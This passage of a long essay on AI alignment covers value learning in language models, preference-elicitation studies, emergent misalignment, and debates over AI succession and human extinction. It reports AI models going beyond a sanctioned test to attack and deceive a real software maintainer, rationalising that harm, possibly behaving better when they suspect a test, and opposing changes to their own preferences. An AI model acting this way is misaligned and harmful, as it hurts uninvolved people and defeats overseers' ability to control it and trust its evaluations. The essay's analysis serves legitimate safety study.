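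Barnett thought MIRI had plainly expected it to be hard to get a machine to judge whether an outcome is good. In an old essay of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a building but doesn't specify that she should arrive unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares described how Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia* and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. GPT-4 doesn't behave like the broom. Anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good, and Barnett judged its answers to be approaching an average person's, though he did not claim that it cared about them.

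Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because getting any preference into a machine is unreliable, and more dangerous when the preference is complicated. Barnett objected that he had explicitly said he was not making the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

Trying to simplify the disagreement, one commenter argued that if programmers can write "call GPT and ask it what's good", the complicated thing has become a very short instruction. Another answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A third objected that a person on the telephone is slower than the machine and lacks most of the context, whereas a language model built into the machine could use everything the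 machine knew.

Barnett is right that developers no longer work in the order Bensinger assumed. But a system that contains a good description of human values also describes much else, including what a reviewer will approve and what an automatic test will mark as correct. The remaining question, as one commenter roughly put it, is what the simplest goal is that would do well in training, given everything the model already represents. For the museum machine that sealed the galleries, pursuing what the curators wanted and pursuing what they would praise might have earned the same reward every day until it controlled the building.

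It is also not obvious how to tell which goal a model has. One commenter challenged people who said GPT-4 only *predicted* human preferences to explain how they knew. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett similarly allows that GPT-4's apparent ethics might be fake, but finds it more plausible that its training generalised well. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the hard part was making powerful AIs care *robustly*, so that they still care in new situations, when they have competing motives, and under much stronger pressure to get results. Experiments can provide evidence on this version of the dispute.

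### An intelligence that couldn't tell what mattered

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes much further than Barnett. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models and that a real paperclip maximiser could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

Heylighen concludes that a language model has no drive of its own to conquer anyone. An animal has to keep itself alive, he argues, so evolution has equipped it with thousands of mechanisms that sort good from bad, such as the bitter taste that makes it spit out a poisonous berry. He traces the urge to dominate to organisms' competition for resources. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and users supply its goals.

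This argument rules out the jealous tyrant of science fiction, but the paperclip maximiser scenario does not assume an urge to dominate. Heylighen has a more interesting reply to that scenario.

1. Any real situation allows far too many sequences of actions for a machine to examine them all. A chess game of 60 turns with 30 possible moves at each has 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.
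2. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant. Researchers call the difficulty of doing so the frame problem.
3. Values are what mark some things as relevant.
4. Language models escape the frame problem because they learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and human values are mixed into that judgement.
5. A machine that judged everything by a single goal would throw these values away and be paralysed.

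Heylighen imagines the maximiser trying to list every obstacle to paperclip production. Besides people, it would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and fixing one problem could cause another, as when replacing wood with metal stops termites but leads to rust. He says an ordinary language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never have this problem, and would never propose human flesh as a raw material. He puts the probability of that proposal at zero because it is so foreign to what people write, "except perhaps" for a model trained on the commentaries on Bostrom.

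The argument falters at its third step. An agent does need a way to decide what to ignore, but it needn't be a humane one. Suppose a chess program considers only the two most promising of about 30 possible moves at each turn. Looking ten turns ahead, it examines 2¹⁰ sequences, or 1,024, instead of 30¹⁰, which is about 590 trillion. It has learned what is relevant *to winning*. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn from experience that rust affects output a great deal and nesting birds hardly at all. The frame problem doesn't require it to look for the perfect plan, and a very good one would be enough to flood the valley.

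Heylighen has a stronger point about current systems. A model learns conflicting values from millions of writers, and he thinks these conflicts limit extreme solutions, much as Loosemore hoped many weak constraints would. If developers build a superintelligence by enlarging such a model, it would not naturally value one goal and nothing else. Heylighen also thinks that training a model to pursue one measure regardless of everything else would make it less creative, which gives developers some reason not to try.

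How much protection this offers depends on what people write. Public documents rarely recommend using people as raw material, but they include many plans for dams, some with a chapter on moving the villagers. A model could therefore propose flooding a valley, compensating the residents and building a small museum, and still closely follow what humans have written.

### Imitation and what comes after it

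AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay co-written by Peter Salib, agrees with much of what Heylighen would later argue. It argues that models that learn by imitating people acquire roughly human goals along with human reasoning. Such models don't appear to maximise anything, according to the essay, and it is hard to imagine one consuming the solar system to keep recounting its paperclips.

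But developers now train their best systems only partly by imitation. A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, then works through long problems in areas such as mathematics and earns rewards for answers that a computer can check. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, learned in a similar way and arrived at strategies no human would have chosen. The essay suggests that this kind of training may push models back towards the strange goals described in the older arguments. It is also a problem for Heylighen's account, because a model becomes likely to produce any plan that earns rewards often enough, whether or not a human author would have written it.

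Even a model that remained similar to the people whose writing it learned from might be dangerous, because people compete for scarce resources and sometimes fight over them when neither side can trust the other. AI Frontiers therefore recommends giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that they have more to gain from cooperation. These rights could help while courts can enforce contracts against both parties, but a superintelligence that already controlled the power stations would not need the courts.

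### Ten American lives

If models do absorb values from text, researchers should be able to identify those values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the order reversed, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

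They then gave every outcome a score, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If one outcome scores a point more than another and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose it about 84% of the time. When scores like these predict the answers well, the preferences hang together.

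Larger models fitted the formula better. The largest had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the cases the researchers sampled. Different companies' models also grew more alike as they grew more capable, probably because they were trained on much the same material. This supports Heylighen's view that models take values from human writing.

The values themselves were less comforting. To compare quantities, the researchers fitted a curve for each kind of good:

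utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, about the same as ten American lives, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this exchange rate in OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

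Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is encouraging for the earlier example of the city with forty museums. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, as goal preservation would predict. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

The method has drawn serious criticism. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o the question about lives on two scales. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model valued lives in different countries equally. On a four-point scale without one, the ranking of countries reappeared. A preference that appears only when a model cannot answer neutrally tells us little about what the model would do when it isn't forced to choose. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries also change with the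 setting in which it is deployed, which makes it doubtful that the model has a single ranking.

Language models' preferences do seem to be consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back. But the paper also found a gap between these preferences and what drives the models' actions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their priorities from those choices. The inferred priorities described the models' later actions substantially better than the priorities the models stated.

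A questionnaire may measure what a model has learned to say about value rather than what it values. An atheist historian of Calvinism could consistently answer a questionnaire as a Calvinist would, without believing the doctrine.

### Hostility from flawed code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they named emergent misalignment. They gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. None of these examples concerned the worth of human beings. Yet the retrained model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of unrelated questions, and it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

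The hostility did not appear when the researchers altered the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the flaws alone don't explain it. The model seems to have become hostile because the code looked like the work of someone deceiving a customer. Researchers at OpenAI later linked the effect to patterns inside the model associated with villainous characters, and found that a modest amount of training on good examples largely reversed it.

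Unlike a paperclip maximiser, the retrained model was hostile. Retraining taught it one kind of villainous behaviour, and it could produce the rest only because it had learned from human writing, which is full of villains. The result fits Heylighen's claim that knowledge and values are linked in language models, but it undercuts much of the reassurance he draws from that claim, because a model's humane values may be its most probable ones and still be replaced by others learned from the same writing.

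The experiment has limits as a forecast. Malicious answers were much rarer on a broader range of questions, and most of them were statements rather than actions. A model that praises the enslavement of humanity when asked for its philosophical views might not act on those views.

### The maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and in one run the model went outside the exercise and tried to compromise the work of an uninvolved software maintainer, deceiving people along the way. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model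 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, and that the tests ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's publicly released models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. One possible defence is that it made a factual mistake and would have stopped if it had known they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a replica with no internet connection.

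On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue in some trials and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise in others.

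As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, and after about four additions it said so more often than not. But its conduct didn't improve. Even with all sixteen additions in place, it went on with the attack in every trial the researchers observed.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials, which they found worrying. In this setting, the explicit prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, while sixteen reminders that a real person would suffer had not reduced it at all.

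This is as close as current evidence comes to Bensinger's genie that knows but doesn't care, though the match is imperfect. Mythos 5 often attacked without considering real-world harm at all, and when it did consider the maintainer, it tended to find poor reasons to think he was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid reasoning, and every example they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though their evidence for that cause is indirect.

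A paperclip maximiser would have no need to excuse harming people, so the model's excuses might mean that it gave this harm some weight, enough to make it justify its decisions but too little to change them. Or the model may have learned from people how they reason when they have already decided. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, which have different implications for Christiano's hope that a slight concern might be enough. A slight concern protects people less if a machine can argue itself out of it.

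Mythos 5 was not unique. Six of the seven models the researchers tested in the replica often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them.

| Model | Maker | Share of runs in which it attempted the full attack | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
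|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
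| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never carried out an attack, but it mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult. The paperclip maximiser left the city alone for a similar reason until it had better weapons. Opus 5.5 never carried out an attack either, and it usually reasoned that attacking would be wrong or outside its task, as one would hope from a model that cared.

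Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do to a real person.

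If Anthropic reduced the behaviour through training, developers can correct at least some failures of this kind within a few months, which supports Barnett's argument. If the models behaved better only because they recognised the test, they resemble Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, which cooperates until the situation changes. Better-disguised tests could help distinguish these explanations, but more capable models will presumably be harder to fool.

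### A painting in a fire

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. This tested whether a model's open-ended answers matched the preferences it had shown when choosing between pairs. On questions of this type, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

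The question doesn't show whether a model would give anything up to protect a painting, because the model has no other job to finish and naming a picture takes no effort. Mythos 5 also gave good answers about the maintainer when it only had to answer.

Researchers could use AISI's method for a harder test. They could give a model a long task, such as clearing space on a crowded server, in which the quickest way to finish was to delete a particular folder. The model's notes would describe the folder as duplicate logs in some runs and as the only recordings of the valley's language in others. The instructions would not mention the folder. If the model deleted the recordings as readily as the logs, it would be giving them no weight, even if it wrote movingly about endangered languages when asked. If it kept them, researchers could make the alternative increasingly slow to measure how many extra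 hours the model would work to avoid deleting them.

A good result would show concern for records. To learn whether the model also cared about the people in them, researchers would need a different task, perhaps asking it to choose a site for the dam. A model could protect every recording on the server and still recommend building it in the valley, reasoning that the archive was complete.

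## 2024 to 2026: whether humans are presumed not worth saving

A model could recommend flooding an inhabited valley without ever considering what its people were worth, which is different from judging them worthless. Some critics think that people who warn about AI ignore this difference and assume a superior mind would inspect humanity and find nothing worth saving.

*The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the danger of superintelligence by Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and three co-authors, argues that a superintelligence would probably treat anything that could interfere with its goal as a threat, and would try to control as many resources as possible. In August 2025 a critic on LessWrong replied that this leads to extinction only if humans have no objective value for a superintelligence to recognise, and that MIRI had tacitly assumed they have none. The critic also accused MIRI of projecting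 human violence onto machines. People don't exterminate every species that might hurt them, the critic argued, but develop vaccines, build fences and sign treaties, and a superintelligence would presumably have better methods still. It could contain people, steer them towards other activities, or take away a few dangerous abilities.

The critic is right that treating something as a threat doesn't require destroying it. If containing humanity took fewer resources than destroying it, a machine that wanted only to neutralise the threat would contain it. But the availability of gentle methods doesn't give the machine a reason to prefer them. Human practice is mixed too. People eradicated smallpox with a vaccine, then kept samples of the virus in two laboratories.

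The critic also asked who the machine would have power over once everyone was dead. It would still have power over sunlight, steel and rivers, which is the kind of power its factories need. MIRI had compared a misaligned AI to a tiger whose trainer controls it with a whip, and the critic replied that a really clever tiger would realize that killing the trainer would end its supply of food. The tiger would have that reason to spare the trainer only until it could feed itself.

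The critic's forecast contains more judgement of human worth than MIRI's. In it, a superintelligence keeps people selectively, favouring close-knit communities where several generations live together and transforming the mass technological society it finds dehumanising. The valley's four hundred speakers might do well under such a machine, but the million residents of the city with forty museums might not.

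### Obstacles and verdicts

*The Problem* describes an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way count as obstacles "in the same way that a wall counts as an obstacle". Treating people this way doesn't require any judgment about their worth. *The Problem* also argues that most of the states of the world a superintelligence might try to produce would be incompatible with human life. This claim concerns how many of those states would have the farmland and breathable air people need, so it could be true even if people were the most valuable things in the universe. It doesn't establish which goals training would produce.

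The standard argument doesn't assume that humans are worthless, or that the machine thinks they are. Humans would die in either case, but indifference may leave them with fewer options, since they could at least argue with a machine that had judged them worthless.

Popular versions of the scenario sometimes include a judgment against humans. In *The Matrix* (1999), a computer program tells its prisoner that human beings are a disease. The Future of Life Institute (2015), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called conscious machines trying to destroy us a science fiction cliché and said the real danger requires neither malevolence nor consciousness. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point that year with an example close to ours: someone who builds a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. But if we shorten this to "we would be ants to a superintelligence",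 it starts to sound as though the machine has ranked us near the bottom.

### People who would accept a successor

Some humans argue that humanity may rightly give way to machines. The best-known example is a quarrel at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the *New York Times* account in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their supplement. Google co-founder Larry Page said people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk said the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human.

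The disagreement apparently ended Page and Musk's friendship. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Page also reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense". These are other people's accounts of what Page said, and Musk, who has told the story publicly, was arguing against him.

In a 2015 talk, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked his audience to imagine that AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone. He asked, "Is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life", given that we succeeded many predecessors? He thought it rather arrogant to expect our form to last forever. In July 2023 he said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession".

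On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, Sutton gave four reasons to expect succession: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most resources and power. Each is open to dispute, and even if all four are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Sutton also defends succession as good, but on a condition. When asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. A paperclip maximiser could gain the most resources and power and still leave the universe much worse, which would not meet his condition.

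Dan Faggella, an American entrepreneur, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He thinks it should be conscious and should keep developing new abilities and new forms of value. A machine that made paperclips forever would fail the second requirement, and probably both. He therefore has strong reason to fear a misaligned AI, even though he would accept the right kind of successor.

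It is hard to tell how common such views are. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the natural next step in evolution. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs will be fitter for survival, and about 10% because AIs will be morally superior. Critch's figures are his own impressions, and people who hold unpopular views may keep them to themselves.

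### What would be bad about extinction

If a machine killed eight billion people, nearly everyone would call that terrible, including most people who think the world would be better without humans. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad for any reason beyond the deaths.

Some say human extinction is bad only if it makes people suffer or die early. On this view, if a superintelligence used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person died peacefully 120 years later, nothing bad would have happened. If it used drones or engineered diseases instead, the suffering and early deaths would be bad, but the absence of humans afterwards would not make the outcome any worse.

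Others think the loss of the future matters as well. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Some people with this general view care about the happiness the future could contain, while others care about projects that take many generations, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. We could add the valley's language to those projects.

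A few philosophers believe the world would be better once humans were gone. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. He rejects killing and wants humanity to end only through people choosing not to have children.

| View | Everyone freely stops having children | A machine kills everyone | Happy AIs live on after the killing |
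|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manner of ending matters | Not bad | Very bad | Makes no difference |
| The lost future matters too | Bad | Even worse | May make up for the lost future |
| The world is better without humans | An improvement | The killing is terrible, its result an improvement | Depends on whether the AIs suffer |

People who care about the lost future disagree about the last column. The machines' happiness won't console someone who mourns the valley's language, but a person who values the future only for its happiness has no reason to insist that the happy beings be human.

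This attitude can become alarming when the numbers are large. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ lives in computer simulations. If we simply add up good lives and count each one equally, killing all eight billion people alive today would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of that future by only one in 10⁴⁸, because it would add ten billion lives on average.

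### Utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people drawn to this kind of reasoning have too much influence over AI. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that many people at the leading AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing and gives no special weight to one's own species. If AIs turn out to be conscious, they might get more pleasure than people do from each watt of power, and developers could copy them almost without limit. The theory would then favour giving them everything. Bostrom used hedonium to raise the same problem for a machine that discovered the true morality, whereas Hendrycks is worried about the people building the machine.

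Hendrycks discusses a paper in which Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman describe digital minds that benefit enormously from resources. They suggest a compromise in which such minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks says this would leave people in a "terrarium". But if the resources include the hundred billion galaxies in Bostrom's earlier example, 0.01% is ten million galaxies, and it is a hundred million times the trillionth that Christiano and Soares argued about. The valley would be safe if people could count on that share.

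Hendrycks's better argument is that the public might not be able to keep humans in charge, even if it votes to limit AIs' power. Some utilitarians might think this would lock in a much worse future, and release AIs capable of taking control. They wouldn't need to want human extinction, only to think the risk was worth taking. Hendrycks calls their influence an insider threat and wants the US government to be ready to block it.

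Hendrycks gives some evidence that people hold such views. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian writer who has worked at the AI research organisation Forethought, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely to answer important moral questions correctly. The evidence about the companies is weaker, and much of it concerns their leaders' personal ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

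On the Effective Altruism Forum, several commenters thought Hendrycks had misdescribed them. One wrote that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with *preventing* extinction. Another pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, since AIs may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer. A utilitarian who hopes for a universe of happy machines also has to solve alignment first, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own arbitrary goals and neglect everyone's happiness, including other AIs'. This is a good answer while alignment remains unsolved, but it doesn't address his question about what these people would do if they trusted the AI and the public didn't.

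The commenters also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, much as slave owners did. His alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. Adelstein had already attacked the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, asking whether morality really says that you matter 360 billion times more than foreign strangers.

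Eigenism seems a poor defence for the valley in particular. A planner in the capital who weighted people by their similarity to her would give four hundred villagers who speak an unfamiliar language less weight than her neighbours. A superintelligence that applied the same theory from its own position might care most about copies of itself. People would matter to it only to the extent that it resembled them or considered itself connected to them.

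### Whether fear of AI repeats the mistake

The economist Robin Hanson makes almost the opposite accusation in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023): people who fear AI are "othering" it, or marking it out for suspicion and domination because it is different. He expects companies to design AIs that think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into jobs made for humans. He also denies that kindness is the main thing keeping the peace among people. Working adults could, for example, band together, kill all the retirees and take their property. Hanson thinks they refrain largely because they fear punishment, and because the next such coalition might come for them.

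The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this charge in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He takes Hanson to be saying that future AIs are no more likely than future humans to murder everyone or create a worthless future, so being more afraid of the AIs is mere prejudice. Carlsmith thinks the first claim needs more argument. An AI trained to fit into the economy may not share human values, and laws may stop protecting people once AIs hold most of the power to enforce them. He also argues that some differences deserve fear, and that it isn't bigotry to lock your door against a neighbour who likes to murder people.

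One reader thought Carlsmith had missed one of Hanson's arguments, that AIs needn't side with one another. Clever people, for example, could unite against everyone else but don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. Another reader answered that this helps only if some of the AIs are reliably on our side. If none are, people may do no better with several AIs in power than with one.

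Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about future humans more seriously. Values have changed greatly over the centuries, and Hanson thinks this is due much more to competition and accident than to reasoning. Our distant descendants may therefore care about things that seem as pointless to us as paperclips. If it is acceptable for people to control AIs' values to prevent a worthless future, it is unclear why they shouldn't control their descendants' values too.

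Hanson points out that we're glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad to have the values it has, even one that wants as much suffering as possible. He suggests asking whether the Greeks would have approved of our values after reflection. Perhaps Aristotle would have, if someone had explained to him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson can't rely on that answer, since he doubts that reason caused the change in values.

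The problem gets worse if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky argued. He considered a future without boredom, or one of pleasant illusions, nearly worthless, but Carlsmith has friends who would accept one or the other. If a small difference in values ruins everything once a powerful mind acts on it, those friends are paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view, and so are most humans from one another's. In the extreme case, I could trust only myself with the future, and not even myself after a book had slightly changed my mind. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky, but he thinks the assumptions lead towards it unless something else counters them, such as evidence that people's values converge when they reflect.

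Carlsmith separates two fears that people often combine, that AIs will kill everyone and take what they own, and that AIs will use their own resources for things we find pointless. He imagines an ordinary country with a growing sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and pay for everything honestly, but they fill their garages and living rooms with neatly sorted boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours may find this a sad waste of a life, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors.

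The villagers depend on the same tolerance. An engineer from the capital may think a festival where people bless a river is no more sensible than a garage full of paperclips. If only things the engineer valued deserved protection, the valley would be in danger well before anyone built a superintelligence. The paperclip maximiser is an enemy because it would flood the valley, not because it values paperclips.

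Tolerance doesn't settle who should control the distant future. Carlsmith admits that it gets difficult to set the rules, such as what belongs to whom and whether rich paperclip lovers should pay taxes to help the poor.

### A future that isn't human

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander could imagine agreeing with either Page or Musk. In one story he tells, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue about politics and make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and destroys all records of human history for their atoms. A maximiser that reasoned carefully might keep a compressed archive, but nobody would ever enjoy it.

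Alexander would want the successors to be conscious, to be distinct individuals, and to care about art, science and philosophy. Some of these traits might arise with almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximiser needs physics. But an interest in music might not, because music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work.

Yudkowsky and Soares would also welcome successors of the right kind. They say they care about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and that humanity should build a superintelligence someday. They say it would be dystopian to freeze civilisation at the values of the twenty-first century. They oppose building a superintelligence now because they expect it to be intolerant of everything else. They argue that most possible minds don't value variety, and that such a mind would leave no room for any other civilisation if it took over.

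Soares illustrates this with a parable about an engineer who values complexity and so isn't worried about an AI he expects to have complex goals. The AI burns humanity for fuel, along with any young alien civilisations it meets, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets ever speak the same lines, but there is no audience, and neither the puppets nor the AI ever feels anything.

Much of the disagreement about succession is therefore about forecasts. If Sutton expected puppet shows, he would have little reason to welcome them as the best the universe could be, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have much less to fear for the distant future if they expected Alexander's robots. Evidence about what training produces could bring the two sides closer.

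Alexander still objects to AIs replacing humans by force. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet that plans to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would want humanity to defend itself, and he doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to want to survive English colonists. He adds that aliens who want to kill us aren't as superior as they think. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AIs that didn't want to do it by force.

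### Reasons a stranger could share

Suppose a peaceful visitor from that alien civilisation comes to the valley before anyone builds the dam. The visitor has no human ancestors and finds the singing unpleasant. It could still have several reasons to want the valley left alone.

If the visitor cares about happiness, it will care that the villagers enjoy their lives, but that alone gives it no reason to object to moving them somewhere they would enjoy more. If it values rare and intricate things, it may treasure a language that took many centuries to form and exists nowhere else. That would be a reason to keep a good archive, and perhaps to keep the language alive too if the visitor wants to see what it becomes. Complexity alone is a poor reason to preserve something, as Soares's puppet example shows.

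The visitor might also give weight to what the villagers want, simply because they want it. Carlsmith regards this as central to being nice to those with different values. Respecting their wishes is the best of these reasons for protecting a living culture, because it doesn't require the visitor to like anything about the festivals. It also favours leaving the villagers free to change or give up their festivals, which an archive or open-air museum would not allow.

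Human culture can therefore be worth keeping from a standpoint very different from ours, but each of these reasons appeals to something the visitor already cares about. An indifferent machine could agree that the villagers are happy, that their language is unique and that they want to stay, and still build the dam. It would have the facts right, so observing more would not change its decision.

Arguments might have more effect on a machine whose goals are still unsettled. Soares expects the first AIs to have conflicting drives, which they will gradually sort out by reflection, and small details could affect where they end up. Such a machine might begin with a weak tendency to respect what others want. Thinking about the valley might lead it to extend that respect to people whose customs it found pointless. Or it might notice that the tendency conflicted with its other drives, and get rid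 of it.
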